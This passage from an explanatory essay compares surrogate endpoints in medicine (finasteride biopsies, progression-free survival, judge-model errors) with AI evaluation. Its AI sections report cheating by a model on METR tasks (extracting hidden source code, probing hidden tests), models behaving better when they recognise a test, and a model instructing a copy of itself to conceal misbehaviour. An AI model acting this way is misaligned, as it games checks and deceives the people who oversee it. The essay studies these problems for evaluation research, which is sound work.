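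OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to find out what they remembered. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or exact details of the problem descriptions. Google's model did so for one problem when given only its identification number. Because GPT-5 had the solutions and could have given hints, OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

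OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected models' exposure to the problems, and it stopped reporting the score. The evidence of exposure is strong, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points exposure had added. The benchmark may well have measured real progress while scores were low and most of the unsolved problems were sound. Like the haemoglobin level, the score became less informative as people pushed it higher.

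When a capability test is used to judge danger, exposure to the test makes a model look more capable than it is, which can cause a false alarm, while faults in the test hide real ability and can give false reassurance. Exposure to a public safety test is more worrying, because a model that has learned to refuse only the published prompts would look safer than it is.

Faulty tests can distort results in medicine as well as in AI evaluation. One laboratory test, for example, overstated how much anacetrapib lowered LDL. A model can also score well because its training data included the test answers, much as a driver can pass an eye test by memorising the chart. Drug trials have no real equivalent, because patients can't improve a scan of their arteries by learning the correct result beforehand.

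OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of exposure. Scores on the benchmark's 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited it for flaws too.

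## Interventions that change the measurement itself

The faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified were at least the same for every model. An error often does little damage to a comparison when it affects both sides equally. But an intervention can change the size of the error on one side, so that the same test no longer measures both equally well.

Suppose 100 patients in each group of a drug trial have a tumour, and a scan finds 80 of the tumours in the untreated group. If the drug makes tumours harder to see without shrinking them, the scan might find only 60 in the treated group, and the drug would appear to have prevented a quarter of tumours. A harmless drug that makes tumours easier to see might raise the count to 90 and so appear to cause cancer.

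**measured effect on the marker = real effect on the marker + change in measurement error**

Randomisation doesn't remove the last term, because the drug itself causes the change. Hiding from radiologists which patients took the drug doesn't help either, because the drug has altered the images they are reading. A larger trial would give a more precise estimate, but the estimate would still include that term.

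### Finasteride and the prostate biopsy

Finasteride shrinks the prostate and lowers the blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein doctors measure to decide who needs a biopsy. The trial that tested whether finasteride prevents prostate cancer counted cancers found on biopsy rather than symptomatic disease or deaths.

In 1996, while the trial was under way, Fleming and DeMets pointed out that finasteride could interfere with this count. Its effect on PSA would change which men had a biopsy during the trial, and about 40% of the men would never have the biopsy planned for the end of the seven years. Because the drug alters the size and texture of the prostate, the rate of false-positive biopsies might also differ between the two groups.

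They also doubted that a biopsy would be a good surrogate even if it worked equally well in both groups. About 30% of men over 50 have a prostate cancer that causes no symptoms, but only 9% develop symptoms and fewer than 3% die of the disease. Finasteride might therefore prevent many harmless cancers without saving any lives, while reducing men's libido and making some of them impotent.

The investigators randomly assigned 18,882 men aged 55 or older to finasteride or a placebo. They had anticipated the problem with PSA and, according to *Finasteride Concentrations and Prostate Cancer Risk*, adjusted the readings of men on finasteride before deciding whether to recommend a biopsy. By the end, they had a cancer diagnosis or a final biopsy for 59.6% of the finasteride group and 63% of the placebo group.

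The first two rows of the table give the results published in 2003, for the men whose cancer status the investigators knew. The last two give deaths among all the men after a median follow-up of 18.4 years.

| | Finasteride | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer | 803 of 4,368 (18.4%) | 1,147 of 4,692 (24.4%) |
| High-grade prostate cancer | 280 of 4,368 (6.4%) | 237 of 4,692 (5.1%) |
| Deaths from prostate cancer | 42 of 9,423 | 56 of 9,457 |
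| Deaths from any cause | 3,048 of 9,423 | 2,979 of 9,457 |

Finasteride cut the risk of a prostate cancer diagnosis by 25% but raised the risk of a high-grade one by 27%. High-grade tumours are the most likely to kill, so the drug seemed to prevent the less dangerous cancers and cause the more dangerous ones. According to The Cancer Letter's *20-year follow-up data are in*, an editorial published with the results advised against using finasteride for prevention. In 2011 the FDA required a warning on the label, and doctors almost entirely stopped prescribing the drug for prevention.

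However, later analyses found that PSA tests and biopsies were better at detecting cancer, including high-grade cancer, in men taking finasteride. In *Long-Term Survival of Participants in the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial*, Thompson, Goodman and colleagues (2013) suggest that this may be because the drug shrinks benign growth in the prostate, which lowers PSA. A biopsy needle samples only a small part of the gland, so it is more likely to hit a tumour when the gland is smaller.

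A moderate improvement in detection could explain the excess. If doctors found 60% of high-grade tumours in the placebo group, they would need to find about 76% in the finasteride group to produce a 27% increase with no real difference between the groups. Better detection would also mean that finasteride had prevented more cancers overall than the trial measured.

Repeating the trial would not have shown which explanation was right. *A tale of two trials* notes that REDUCE, a trial of a drug in the same class, also found fewer cancers overall but more high-grade ones. Both explanations fit that result, because a similar drug could cause the same high-grade cancers or the same change in detection.

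Deaths were a better test because finasteride can't change whether a death is recorded. Thompson and colleagues found almost identical survival after 15 years, 78.0% on finasteride and 78.2% on placebo, but they didn't know the cause of most of the deaths. The investigators later matched the men to a national database of causes of death. The ASCO Post reports a hazard ratio of 0.75 for death from prostate cancer (confidence interval 0.50 to 1.12). Of the men who died of it, 18 on finasteride and 20 on placebo had high-grade tumours, according to Targeted Oncology's *Finasteride effective in preventing prostate cancer*.

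If finasteride had caused dozens of dangerous cancers, more men taking it should have died of prostate cancer. The confidence interval for deaths from prostate cancer excludes an increase of more than 12%, so the excess of high-grade tumours was probably mostly an artefact of the measurement. There were only 98 of these deaths, so a small real increase in dangerous tumours is still possible. The FDA's warning was still on the label when SWOG, the trial group, published *The Final Verdict on Finasteride* (2019).

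The same interval also includes no benefit, so Fleming and DeMets may have been right that the drug would prevent cancers without preventing deaths. Deaths from any cause can't settle this, because prostate cancer accounted for fewer than 2% of them. But avoiding a diagnosis can still benefit a man by sparing him surgery or radiation, which often cause sexual, urinary or bowel problems.

### Patients who leave a trial early

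A treatment can also distort a measurement by changing which patients stay in the trial long enough to be measured. Cancer trials often measure progression-free survival, the time until a patient's tumour grows past a set threshold or the patient dies. When a patient leaves follow-up before either happens, statisticians usually count the time only up to that date, which is called censoring, and assume that the patient would afterwards have fared like those who stayed.

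That assumption fails if the sickest patients are the ones who leave. Suppose a drug has no effect on tumours, and 50 of the 100 patients in each group will get worse within six months. If side effects drive 20 of those 50 out of the drug group early, only 30 of the remaining 80 will get worse, so the drug will seem to have slowed the disease, with a rate of about 38% against 50% in the other group.

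Side effects may have changed the measurement in BOLERO-2, a trial of everolimus in women with advanced breast cancer. The drug lengthened progression-free survival by 6.5 months but did not improve overall survival. Kemp and Prasad (2017), in *Surrogate endpoints in oncology*, note that everolimus is quite toxic and that many patients had to reduce their dose. They consider it almost certain that some patients' records in the drug group ended early because of side effects. In a separate analysis, they found that the 6.5-month gain could disappear under different assumptions about the patients who left.

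The analysis shows that the gain depends on an assumption that is hard to check, but it doesn't show that the gain was false. Everolimus may have delayed tumour growth without helping patients live longer. Overall survival is less vulnerable to the problem because investigators can often find out whether a patient has died even after she stops coming for scans.

### Unequal errors by a judge model

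AI developers often use one language model to grade the answers of another. The grader, or judge model, makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of good answers that it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. The measured pass rate includes the good answers it passes correctly and the bad answers it passes by mistake:

**measured pass rate = sensitivity × true pass rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true pass rate)**

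Schultzberg works out what happens when a developer uses such a judge to compare two versions of a system. In his example, the judge has a specificity of 0.95, and the new version gives good answers 65% of the time, compared with 63% for the old one.

| | True pass rate | Sensitivity | Measured pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 63% | 0.90 | 58.55% |
| New version, if the judge is equally accurate | 65% | 0.90 | 60.25% |
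| New version, if the judge is less sensitive to its good answers | 65% | 0.87 | 58.30% |

If the judge is equally accurate on both versions, the measured gain is 1.7 points, or 85% of the true gain. The judge's sensitivity and specificity add up to 1.85, and the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by that sum minus 1. Every difference measured with this judge would shrink by the same proportion, so the developer would still rank the changes correctly.

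If the judge's sensitivity is three points lower on the new version, it wrongly fails another 3% of the good answers, which make up 65% of the total. This lowers the measured pass rate by 1.95 points, turning the gain of 1.7 points into a loss of 0.25 points.

More test items would make this problem worse. With 1,000 items per version, chance variation of about 2 points would hide such a small difference, and the developer would probably call the test inconclusive. With a million items, chance variation would shrink to about 0.07 points, and the developer would wrongly be almost certain that the better version was worse.

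The judge's accuracy might differ between versions simply because the versions write in different styles. Schultzberg cites evidence that language models recognise and favour their own writing, so a judge built on the same model as the old version might score a new version too low if it uses a different model. He suggests that replacing the underlying model may cause this bias even if a small change to its instructions doesn't. If so, the measurement would be least reliable for the largest changes.

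A judge whose accuracy changes after training could also give false reassurance about safety. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are harmful both before and after safety training, but the training makes the harmful ones sound more polite. If the judge catches 90% of them before the training and 60% afterwards, the measured rate falls from 9% to 6%. The developer would report that harmful answers had fallen by a third, although the true rate was still 10%.

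Unlike the finasteride investigators, developers can correct for this error by having people check the same answers that the judge graded. Schultzberg recommends doing this for answers from both versions and estimating the judge's accuracy separately for each. Measuring the difference in sensitivity with a standard error of one point would take roughly 2,000 good answers from each version. Without these human checks, if a developer knew only that the judge's accuracy differed by at most three points between versions, the measured loss of 0.25 could reflect a true change anywhere from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 3.2.

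This correction depends on people being able to recognise a good answer. When harmful requests involve specialised fields, the people checking the answers may miss the same errors as the judge.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and cheating

A drug may alter a laboratory reading by accident, but an AI agent can work out how its test is scored and exploit the scoring. METR (2026) found this in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time.

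METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

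METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. This is too low if the model could have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on. Counting the cheating as success gives more than 270 hours, which is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks, and credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding attempts with cheating gives 71 hours, but the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 because no data remain for several of the long tasks that are most informative.

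METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same attempts. When models rarely cheat, the way evaluators count the few cases hardly affects the scores, so the trend from one model to the next is fairly clear. A model that cheats more than its predecessors can't be reliably compared with them, even if the tasks stay the same.

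The right way to count cheating also depends on what the score is for. A company that wants to know whether the model can finish a week's programming should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about AI systems breaking into computers should be less willing to count it as failure, since getting hidden source code out of a test environment takes some of the same skills.

METR nevertheless judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. This seems reasonable for a model roughly on the trend. But an evaluator who relies on the trend whenever the measurement fails would be slow to notice a model far above that trend.

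### Models that recognise a test

Cheating usually leaves traces in the record of what the model did, but it is harder to notice when a model behaves well because it has recognised the test. People in a drug trial may also behave differently because they know they are in one, but if nobody knows who is on the drug, this should affect both groups about equally. Training can change how often a model recognises a test, so its scores from before and after training may not be comparable.

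Suppose a model deceives its users in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and 1% of those it recognises as tests. Before safety training it recognises 20% of tests, so evaluators measure a deception rate of 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1% = 8.2%. If the only effect of the training is that the model now recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate falls by about two-thirds, to 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%, but the model still deceives users as often as before.

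A September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, raised this possibility. The researchers trained models not to scheme, meaning not to pursue hidden aims through covert actions such as withholding information or secretly breaking rules. After the training, the models took fewer covert actions in tests, but in their written reasoning they more often mentioned being tested.

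The researchers then added or removed thoughts about being tested in the reasoning to see whether these thoughts affected covert actions. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) report in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* that reasoning about being tested made covert actions less frequent. They conclude that the improvement after training may partly reflect awareness of the tests. Some of the improvement may also be real, but the experiment does not show how much.

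Heidari and colleagues cite two other studies that disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested matters. Aranguri and Bloom found that stating it was being tested made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse requests more often on a safety benchmark. Knecht and colleagues added and removed such statements in several open models and found little effect on the models' answers.

These results may be compatible, because different models and tests could easily produce different effects. Or a model's written reasoning may leave out some of what influences its answers. In a third study that Heidari and colleagues describe, Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on documents about how evaluations are designed. The models then scored as safer without mentioning a test. If awareness of being tested can work this way, deleting sentences about it from the reasoning would not remove its effect.

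Developers most often measure test awareness by having a judge model search the tested model's written reasoning for statements about being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found very few such statements in its tests of whether models exploit loopholes, but cautions that models are probably sometimes aware without revealing it.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked the models after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of tests in which the model said without being asked that it was being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A developer who relied on unprompted statements would have concluded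 that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

The 45.5% may overestimate how often the newer model noticed at the time, because the question could have prompted it to reconsider. But the two measures moved in opposite directions, so at least one of them is a poor guide to how awareness changed.

### Can evaluators correct for awareness?

One reply is that awareness of being tested is just another source of error, which evaluators can measure and subtract. In the invented example, they could look only at the tests the model didn't recognise. They would find deception in 10% of those cases both before and after training, and correctly conclude that the training had not reduced deception.

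Discarding the tests that a model recognised works only if evaluators know which ones it recognised. If they relied on what the model wrote, as with the 2.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, they might discard a few tests and keep many more that the model had also recognised. The remaining tests might also be unusual. A model may fail to recognise a test because the test is short or simple, and such a test may give the model less reason to deceive.

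Researchers have therefore tried to detect awareness in a model's internal activity. Heidari and colleagues tested six open models and found a pattern in each that distinguished test prompts from ordinary conversations better than chance. But the strength of the pattern on a particular prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention being tested. For four of the six models, it predicted this no better than a randomly chosen pattern.

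That could mean that either the pattern or the models' statements are a poor measure of awareness. To find out which, researchers would need to know when a model had really recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, and not to mention testing in its written reasoning. They then checked whether three kinds of tool for reading the model's internal activity could predict when the sign would appear. None could do so reliably, even though the model relied on fairly obvious cues.

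The experiment may not be typical of safety tests. The model, when told that it belonged to the family of models that use the sign, added it to 99.7% of the questions on one multiple-choice exam but to only 5% of the prompts on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. It seems to have learned mainly to recognise exam questions. Donnelly and colleagues also deliberately built the tools on the original model, before it learned to use the sign, and tools built for the specific model being tested might do better.

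Evaluators might not need to detect a model's awareness of being tested if they could suppress it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during tests as it did with real users. This correction is therefore possible, at least for someone with access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack.

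But Hua and colleagues had trained the difference into the model, so they knew what it should do with real users and could tell that the adjustment had worked. With an ordinary model, an evaluator who made the same adjustment and saw no bad behaviour wouldn't know whether the model was safe or the adjustment had failed. Some evaluators have decided they can't correct for the problem well enough. Heidari and colleagues mention a case that Anthropic reported in 2026, in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model said so often that it was being tested.

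To check whether a correction works, evaluators need to know how the model behaves in real use, much as the finasteride investigators needed records of deaths. Some of this evidence exists for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports that OpenAI extensively monitored its own staff's use of the model and found several incidents, including some in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught such behaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also have caught something worse.

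METR added that it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehavior, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks evaluators could rule this out only with deep access to a developer's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release testing does not provide.

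## Testing whether effects on a score predict effects on the outcome

Records of real use, such as the death records for finasteride, can show that people drew the wrong conclusion from a score in one case, but not whether the same score will correctly predict the next drug's effect on the outcome. To find that out, medical statisticians collect many randomised trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, and check whether the trials with larger effects on the surrogate also had larger effects on the outcome. Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and colleagues developed the standard version of this method around 2000.

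### One point for each trial

Researchers plot each trial as a point on a graph, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate on the horizontal axis and its effect on the outcome on the vertical axis. In cancer research both effects are usually hazard ratios, so a trial might sit at 0.7 for tumour growth and 0.9 for death. According to *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials*, researchers then fit a straight line through the points, usually giving some trials more weight than others.

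The trial-level R² measures how closely the points follow the line. An R² of 1 means that the line predicts each trial's effect on the outcome exactly from its effect on the surrogate, while an R² of 0 means that the line does not help predict it. An R² of 0.5 means that the line accounts for half of the variation between trials in the effect on the outcome.

Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) considers a surrogate valid only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the correlation, R, is at or above 0.85, and invalid if the whole interval is at or below 0.7. Otherwise, the surrogate's validity is unclear. The two limits correspond to R² values of about 0.72 and 0.49. Kemp and Prasad call the cut-offs arbitrary but useful.

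Burzykowski and Buyse proposed the surrogate threshold effect in 2006. It is the smallest effect on the surrogate that lets researchers predict a benefit with a chosen level of confidence, which a company can't work out from R² alone. Suppose that in past trials, each month of delay in tumour growth was associated with half a month of extra survival, and that a prediction for a new trial has a margin of error of two months either way. A drug that delays growth by three months should add 1.5 months of survival, but the plausible range runs from −0.5 to 3.5 months, so the drug might shorten lives. At a delay of four months, the range starts at zero, so the threshold is four months. If the margin of error were five months, the threshold would be ten months.

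Kemp and Prasad object that researchers don't know in advance what size of gain will predict survival, so they may try many cut-offs until one works by chance. This is a good reason to distrust a cut-off found by searching. It applies less to a cut-off that researchers calculate once from the fitted line, although any error in the line also affects the cut-off.

### Why predicting patients is not enough

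Some women with breast cancer receive drugs before surgery. If the surgeon then finds no invasive cancer left, the patient has had a pathological complete response. Women with a complete response do much better afterwards, which made complete response an attractive surrogate. In *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (2022), Buyse, Saad and colleagues contrast it with disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. Their figures for disease-free survival come from trials in women whose tumours had high levels of the protein HER2.

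| | Complete response | Disease-free survival |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome it replaces | Time until the cancer progresses or returns, or the patient dies | Time until the patient dies |
| Trials (patients) | 12 (11,955) | 8 (21,480) |
| Individual-level association | Hazard ratio 0.44 for women with a complete response against those without | Correlation 0.90 |
| Trial-level R² (95% confidence interval) | 0.03 (0.00–0.25) | 0.85 (0.67–1.00) |

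A doctor could use either measure to judge a patient's prospects. But a drug's effect on the rate of complete response barely predicts its effect on later relapse and death. Some researchers objected that the 12 trials compared very different treatments and mixed several types of breast cancer, and argued for accepting complete response as a surrogate based on the individual-level association alone. Buyse and colleagues reply that the individual-level association isn't evidence about treatment effects, even if the trial-level analysis is flawed.

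Disease-free survival did far better, though the analysis excluded one outlying trial, and the lower end of the interval is still just below IQWiG's threshold. It also gives results years sooner. In these trials, it took about 6 years for the cancer to return or the patient to die in 20% of cases, and about 13 years for 20% of patients to die.

Off-pathway effects and shared causes can both produce a strong individual-level association and a weak trial-level one. Doctors can also produce this pattern by changing the treatment when they see the marker, and Buyse and colleagues think this third cause may matter most. Suppose that 85% of women with a complete response survive for ten years, compared with 65% of the others, and that the response itself causes the difference. If a new drug raises the response rate from 20% to 40%, survival should rise from 69% to 73%. But if doctors give stronger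 treatment after surgery to every woman without a complete response, and 80% of those women now survive, overall survival is 81% without the new drug and 82% with it. The drug's benefit shrinks from four percentage points to one, even though the drug affects survival only through the surrogate.

The same could happen with dangerous-capability scores. If developers put their strongest safeguards on the models that score highest, those models may do no more harm than lower-scoring ones. A graph of harm against score would then be flat, and readers might conclude that the tests were useless, even though developers had added the safeguards that kept harm down because of the test results.

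Prentice's condition, that the outcome depends on the treatment only through the surrogate, doesn't guarantee a good trial-level association either. Schultzberg proves that each can hold without the other. For example, every change to a product might affect users only through a score, yet raising the score might help users after some changes and hurt them after others. The score would then satisfy the condition for each change, but we couldn't use it to predict whether the next change would help users.

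Another approach, principal stratification, is meant to test a surrogate within a single trial. It groups patients by two surrogate readings, the one they would have with the treatment and the one they would have without it. If the surrogate is good, the treatment should have little effect on the outcome in patients whose two readings are the same and a real effect in at least some of the others. But researchers see only one of each patient's two readings, so grouping patients this way usually requires strong, untestable assumptions, as Wolfson and Henn (2014) explain in *Hard, harder, hardest*. AI evaluators can record both scores by giving a model the same prompt before and after a change, but they still can't see what the same user would have done with each version.

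### How often surrogates fail

CAST, torcetrapib and fluoride are famous because the surrogates failed, and few people write case studies of surrogates that worked as expected. A list of such cases therefore shows only that surrogates can fail. Reviews that count both successes and failures give a better idea of how often surrogates fail, and cancer research has more of these reviews than any other field.

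Kemp and Prasad cite a systematic review that found 65 pairings of a surrogate with survival in a particular cancer setting. The trial-level correlation was weak (0.7 or less) in 52%, medium in 25% and strong (0.85 or more) in 23%. The review used a looser standard than IQWiG, because it took the best estimate of each correlation and ignored the uncertainty around it. Only 5 of the 36 validation studies attempted an exhaustive search, and those five obtained usable data from only about half of the relevant trials.

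Results vary widely for tumour shrinkage, one of the most common surrogates. *A systematic review of meta-analyses assessing the validity of tumour response endpoints* (Cooper, Tappenden and colleagues, 2020) found 63 studies covering 20 types of cancer, with no clear pattern by type. Shrinkage generally predicted overall survival less well than it predicted progression-free survival, which is itself a surrogate.

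Regulators often lack evidence of even a weak correlation. From 2009 to 2014, the FDA approved cancer drugs for 55 uses based on a surrogate. Kemp and Prasad report what trial-level evidence existed for those surrogates.

| Trial-level correlation with survival | Accelerated approvals | Traditional approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had studied it | 21 | 15 |
| Weak | 4 | 8 |
| Medium | 0 | 4 |
| Strong | 0 | 3 |
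| Total | 25 | 30 |

Accelerated approval lets a drug reach patients early, but its maker must run further trials to confirm the benefit. For example, the FDA approved bevacizumab for a type of advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it delayed progression by 5.9 months. Later trials found more toxicity and no improvement in survival or quality of life, and the approval for that use ended in 2011.

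Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff followed 46 such approvals for at least five years, counting each use of a drug separately. OncLive reports that 43% had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials. According to AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), companies had withdrawn 22%, and 15% were still in trials after a median of 6.3 years. These figures imply that about four in ten had completed their trials without showing a benefit, and that about half of those were still on the market.

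A count of approvals gives a rarely used drug the same weight as a widely used one. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, instead counted patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. They estimated that 178,708 people received drugs for 90 uses during early access, and that 45.3% received a drug with a demonstrated survival benefit. Since 79.9% received drugs that the FDA later fully approved for that use, at least a third received a fully approved drug that had not been shown to lengthen life. The FDA can grant full approval in such cases because confirmatory trials often use a surrogate too.

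The benefits were also uneven. Naci and colleagues estimated that early access added about 76,000 years of life, 68% of them from just three approvals. Two of those approvals were for immunotherapy drugs, nivolumab in melanoma and pembrolizumab in lung cancer. Trusting surrogates can therefore do a lot of good overall even if most of the drugs approved this way add little.

*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* covers a longer period, from 1992 to 2022, and gives a lower figure. Of 102 confirmatory trials, 34 found a significant effect on survival. Only 35 reported on quality of life, and 14 of those found a significant effect.

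All these counts could make surrogates look worse than they are. A trial can miss a real gain in survival because it is too small, or because patients in the comparison group receive other effective drugs once their cancer progresses. The counts also mostly record cases where an expected benefit didn't appear, so they don't show that reversals like the one in CAST are common. But they do show that the failures among cancer drugs aren't just cherry-picked examples, since surrogates that reliably predict survival are the exception there.

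*Surrogate endpoints in trials* (Ciani, Manyara and colleagues, 2022) cites a comparison that extends beyond regulatory approvals. Trials with a surrogate as their main measure reported larger effects than trials that measured what matters to patients, with a ratio of odds ratios of 1.46 (confidence interval 1.05 to 2.04). If a treatment multiplied the odds of a good result by 1.5 in a trial that measured what matters to patients, a comparable trial with a surrogate would on average report a factor of about 2.2. The two sets of trials tested different treatments, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. A larger effect on a surrogate can be accurate, but a doctor or an insurer who takes it for the effect on patients' health would overestimate the benefit.

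Some surrogates have passed the trial-level test. Kemp and Prasad cite disease-free survival after surgery for colon cancer, with an R² of 0.9. Buyse and colleagues add similar measures in stomach cancer and melanoma, and survival without metastases in localised prostate cancer. These surrogates all count a cancer's return or spread, which is much closer to death than tumour shrinkage is.

Outside cancer, the usual examples of successful surrogates are LDL cholesterol and the amount of HIV in the blood (viral load). Ciani and colleagues list both among the markers that regulators have used to license drugs. Regulatory use alone doesn't prove a strong trial-level association, but both markers have better support than most. The statin trials support LDL, though evacetrapib showed that their results don't apply to every drug that lowers it. HIV causes AIDS, and the drugs work by stopping the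 virus from multiplying, so viral load comes close to the ideal of a single causal chain.

A surrogate can also become less predictive over time. In advanced colorectal cancer, 10 trials with 1,744 patients gave an R² of 0.98 for progression-free survival. A later analysis of 22 trials with 16,762 patients gave 0.46, and the two confidence intervals don't overlap. Buyse and colleagues link the fall to better treatments for patients whose cancer has progressed, which made a delay in progression less predictive of how long a patient would live.

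A weak surrogate may still help in deciding when to stop a trial. *Surrogate endpoints in advanced sarcoma trials* found moderate individual-level associations but not enough evidence to validate any of its three candidate surrogates at the trial level. It recommends keeping survival as the main measure in phase 3 and using the surrogates to stop trials that look futile.

### A rule for releasing changes to an AI product

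Schultzberg applies the same method to products built on language models, treating each change to the product as a trial. The developer measures the change's effect on an evaluation score offline and its effect on users in an A/B test. After enough changes, the developer can estimate how well the effect on the score predicts the effect on users, and use that relationship to decide what to do with the next change.

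Under the rule, the developer releases the change without an A/B test if the score makes it likely enough that the change will help users, and rejects the change if the score makes it likely enough that it won't. Otherwise, the developer runs an A/B test.

Schultzberg's main example is an invented customer-support agent. The score is the share of sample replies that resolve the customer's problem correctly. The outcome is the share of real problems resolved without a handover to a person or a second request within seven days. Past changes raised the score by 0.5 points on average and the outcome by 0.05 points, and the trial-level R² is 0.6. From these figures, the spread of past effects and the precision of the score, the best prediction for a new change is:

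**predicted effect on the outcome = 0.05 + 0.093 × (measured change in score − 0.5)**

The true effect varies around this prediction with a standard deviation of 0.216 points. Schultzberg allows a 10% risk of a wrong decision, so the prediction must be at least 1.28 standard deviations above zero, or 0.277 points. The prediction reaches 0.277 when the change in score is 0.5 + (0.277 − 0.05) ÷ 0.093, or about 2.94 points. It reaches −0.277 when the change in score is −3.02 points.

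| Measured change in score | Predicted effect on the outcome | Chance that the change doesn't help | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −0.37 | 96% | Reject |
| 0 | 0.00 | 49% | A/B test |
| +1 | +0.10 | 33% | A/B test |
| +2.94 | +0.28 | 10% | Release |
| +5 | +0.47 | 1.5% | Release |

A one-point gain, which would please many developers, here leaves a one-in-three chance that users are no better off. Under the rule, the developer can release only about 14% of changes and reject 6% without an A/B test, and still has to test the other four out of five. With an R² of 0.3, the developer could release fewer than 3% this way. An R² of 0.6 is higher than that of most of the cancer surrogates, yet IQWiG would still call such a surrogate's validity unclear.

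When a company estimates R² from its own records, random error in both measured effects obscures the relation between them. In the example, a developer who simply correlated the measured effects would get an R² of 0.24 instead of 0.6. Schultzberg corrects for this by subtracting the known amount of random error, but the correction can fail if the score and the outcome come from the same user sessions, because their errors may then be correlated. With an error correlation of 0.5, the estimated R² rises to 0.98 and the rule exceeds its 10% limit.

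Old records can also mislead because most companies run A/B tests only on changes that already looked good offline. In one of Schultzberg's examples, this selection makes the relation look stronger than it is, even though the narrower range of scores might be expected to weaken it. The correction subtracts more error than the selected scores contain, so a true R² of 0.6 is estimated as 1.

The rule is also more reliable when the developer has more past changes to learn from. In simulations with a 5% limit on bad releases, the rule exceeded the limit in 20% of cases with 100 past changes and in 6% with 400. Few medical surrogates have been studied in close to 100 trials.

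### A test on 183 headlines

Schultzberg tried the method on the Upworthy Research Archive, a public collection of 32,487 experiments in which a news site randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article. He used a portion set aside for exploration and kept 183 comparisons after excluding tests with faulty randomisation or too few readers. The language model GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get. The outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

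The corrected R² was 0.023, about as low as the figure for complete response in breast cancer. The rule required a score increase of 134 points to release a new headline, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so all 183 changes went to an A/B test. Measurement error doesn't explain the weak relation, because both effects were measured fairly precisely.

However, the test was a poor match for the outcome, because the judge gave higher scores to headlines that didn't withhold the point of the story, and withholding the point is a well-known way to get clicks. A score designed to predict clicks might have done much better. The headlines also fell into ten groups by type of change, with only 9 to 27 comparisons in each, too few to rule out a useful relation within a group. The result is therefore weak evidence about evaluation scores in general, but it does show that a precise score can be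 almost useless for predicting an outcome, and that the rule then defaults to testing everything.

### Mixing unlike changes

A developer with too few records could combine different kinds of change, but Schultzberg shows that this can produce a strong relation even when there is none within each kind. Suppose that prompt edits lower both the score and the outcome by 3 points on average, new models raise both by 3, and within each kind the two effects vary independently with a variance of 1. Then R² within each kind is zero, and the score doesn't help the developer choose between two prompt edits or two models.

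Combining the two groups adds variation from the difference between their averages. The variance of each effect becomes 1 + 3² = 10 and the covariance becomes 3² = 9, so R² is 9² ÷ (10 × 10) = 0.81. A high score now predicts a good outcome only because it indicates that the change was probably a new model, which the developer already knew.

In a more realistic simulation, R² was 0.72 for one kind of change and 0.02 for the other. Pooling them gave 0.27, which describes neither kind well. When Schultzberg applied a rule based on the pooled data to the second kind, with a 5% limit on bad releases, 10.6% of the changes it released failed to help. A rule based on the second kind alone would have sent every change to an A/B test.

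The developer can check for this by estimating the relation separately for each kind of change, but only if it has identified the right kinds. In another simulation, one change in five belonged to an unrecognised group for which scores predicted the outcome poorly. The estimated R² was about right for all the changes together, but 26% of releases failed to help, exceeding the 10% limit.

The usual way to validate a benchmark is to compare models of very different ability, which Schultzberg calls the extreme case of this problem. Even if people prefer the higher-scoring models, a developer who gains two points by editing a prompt can't assume that the product has improved.

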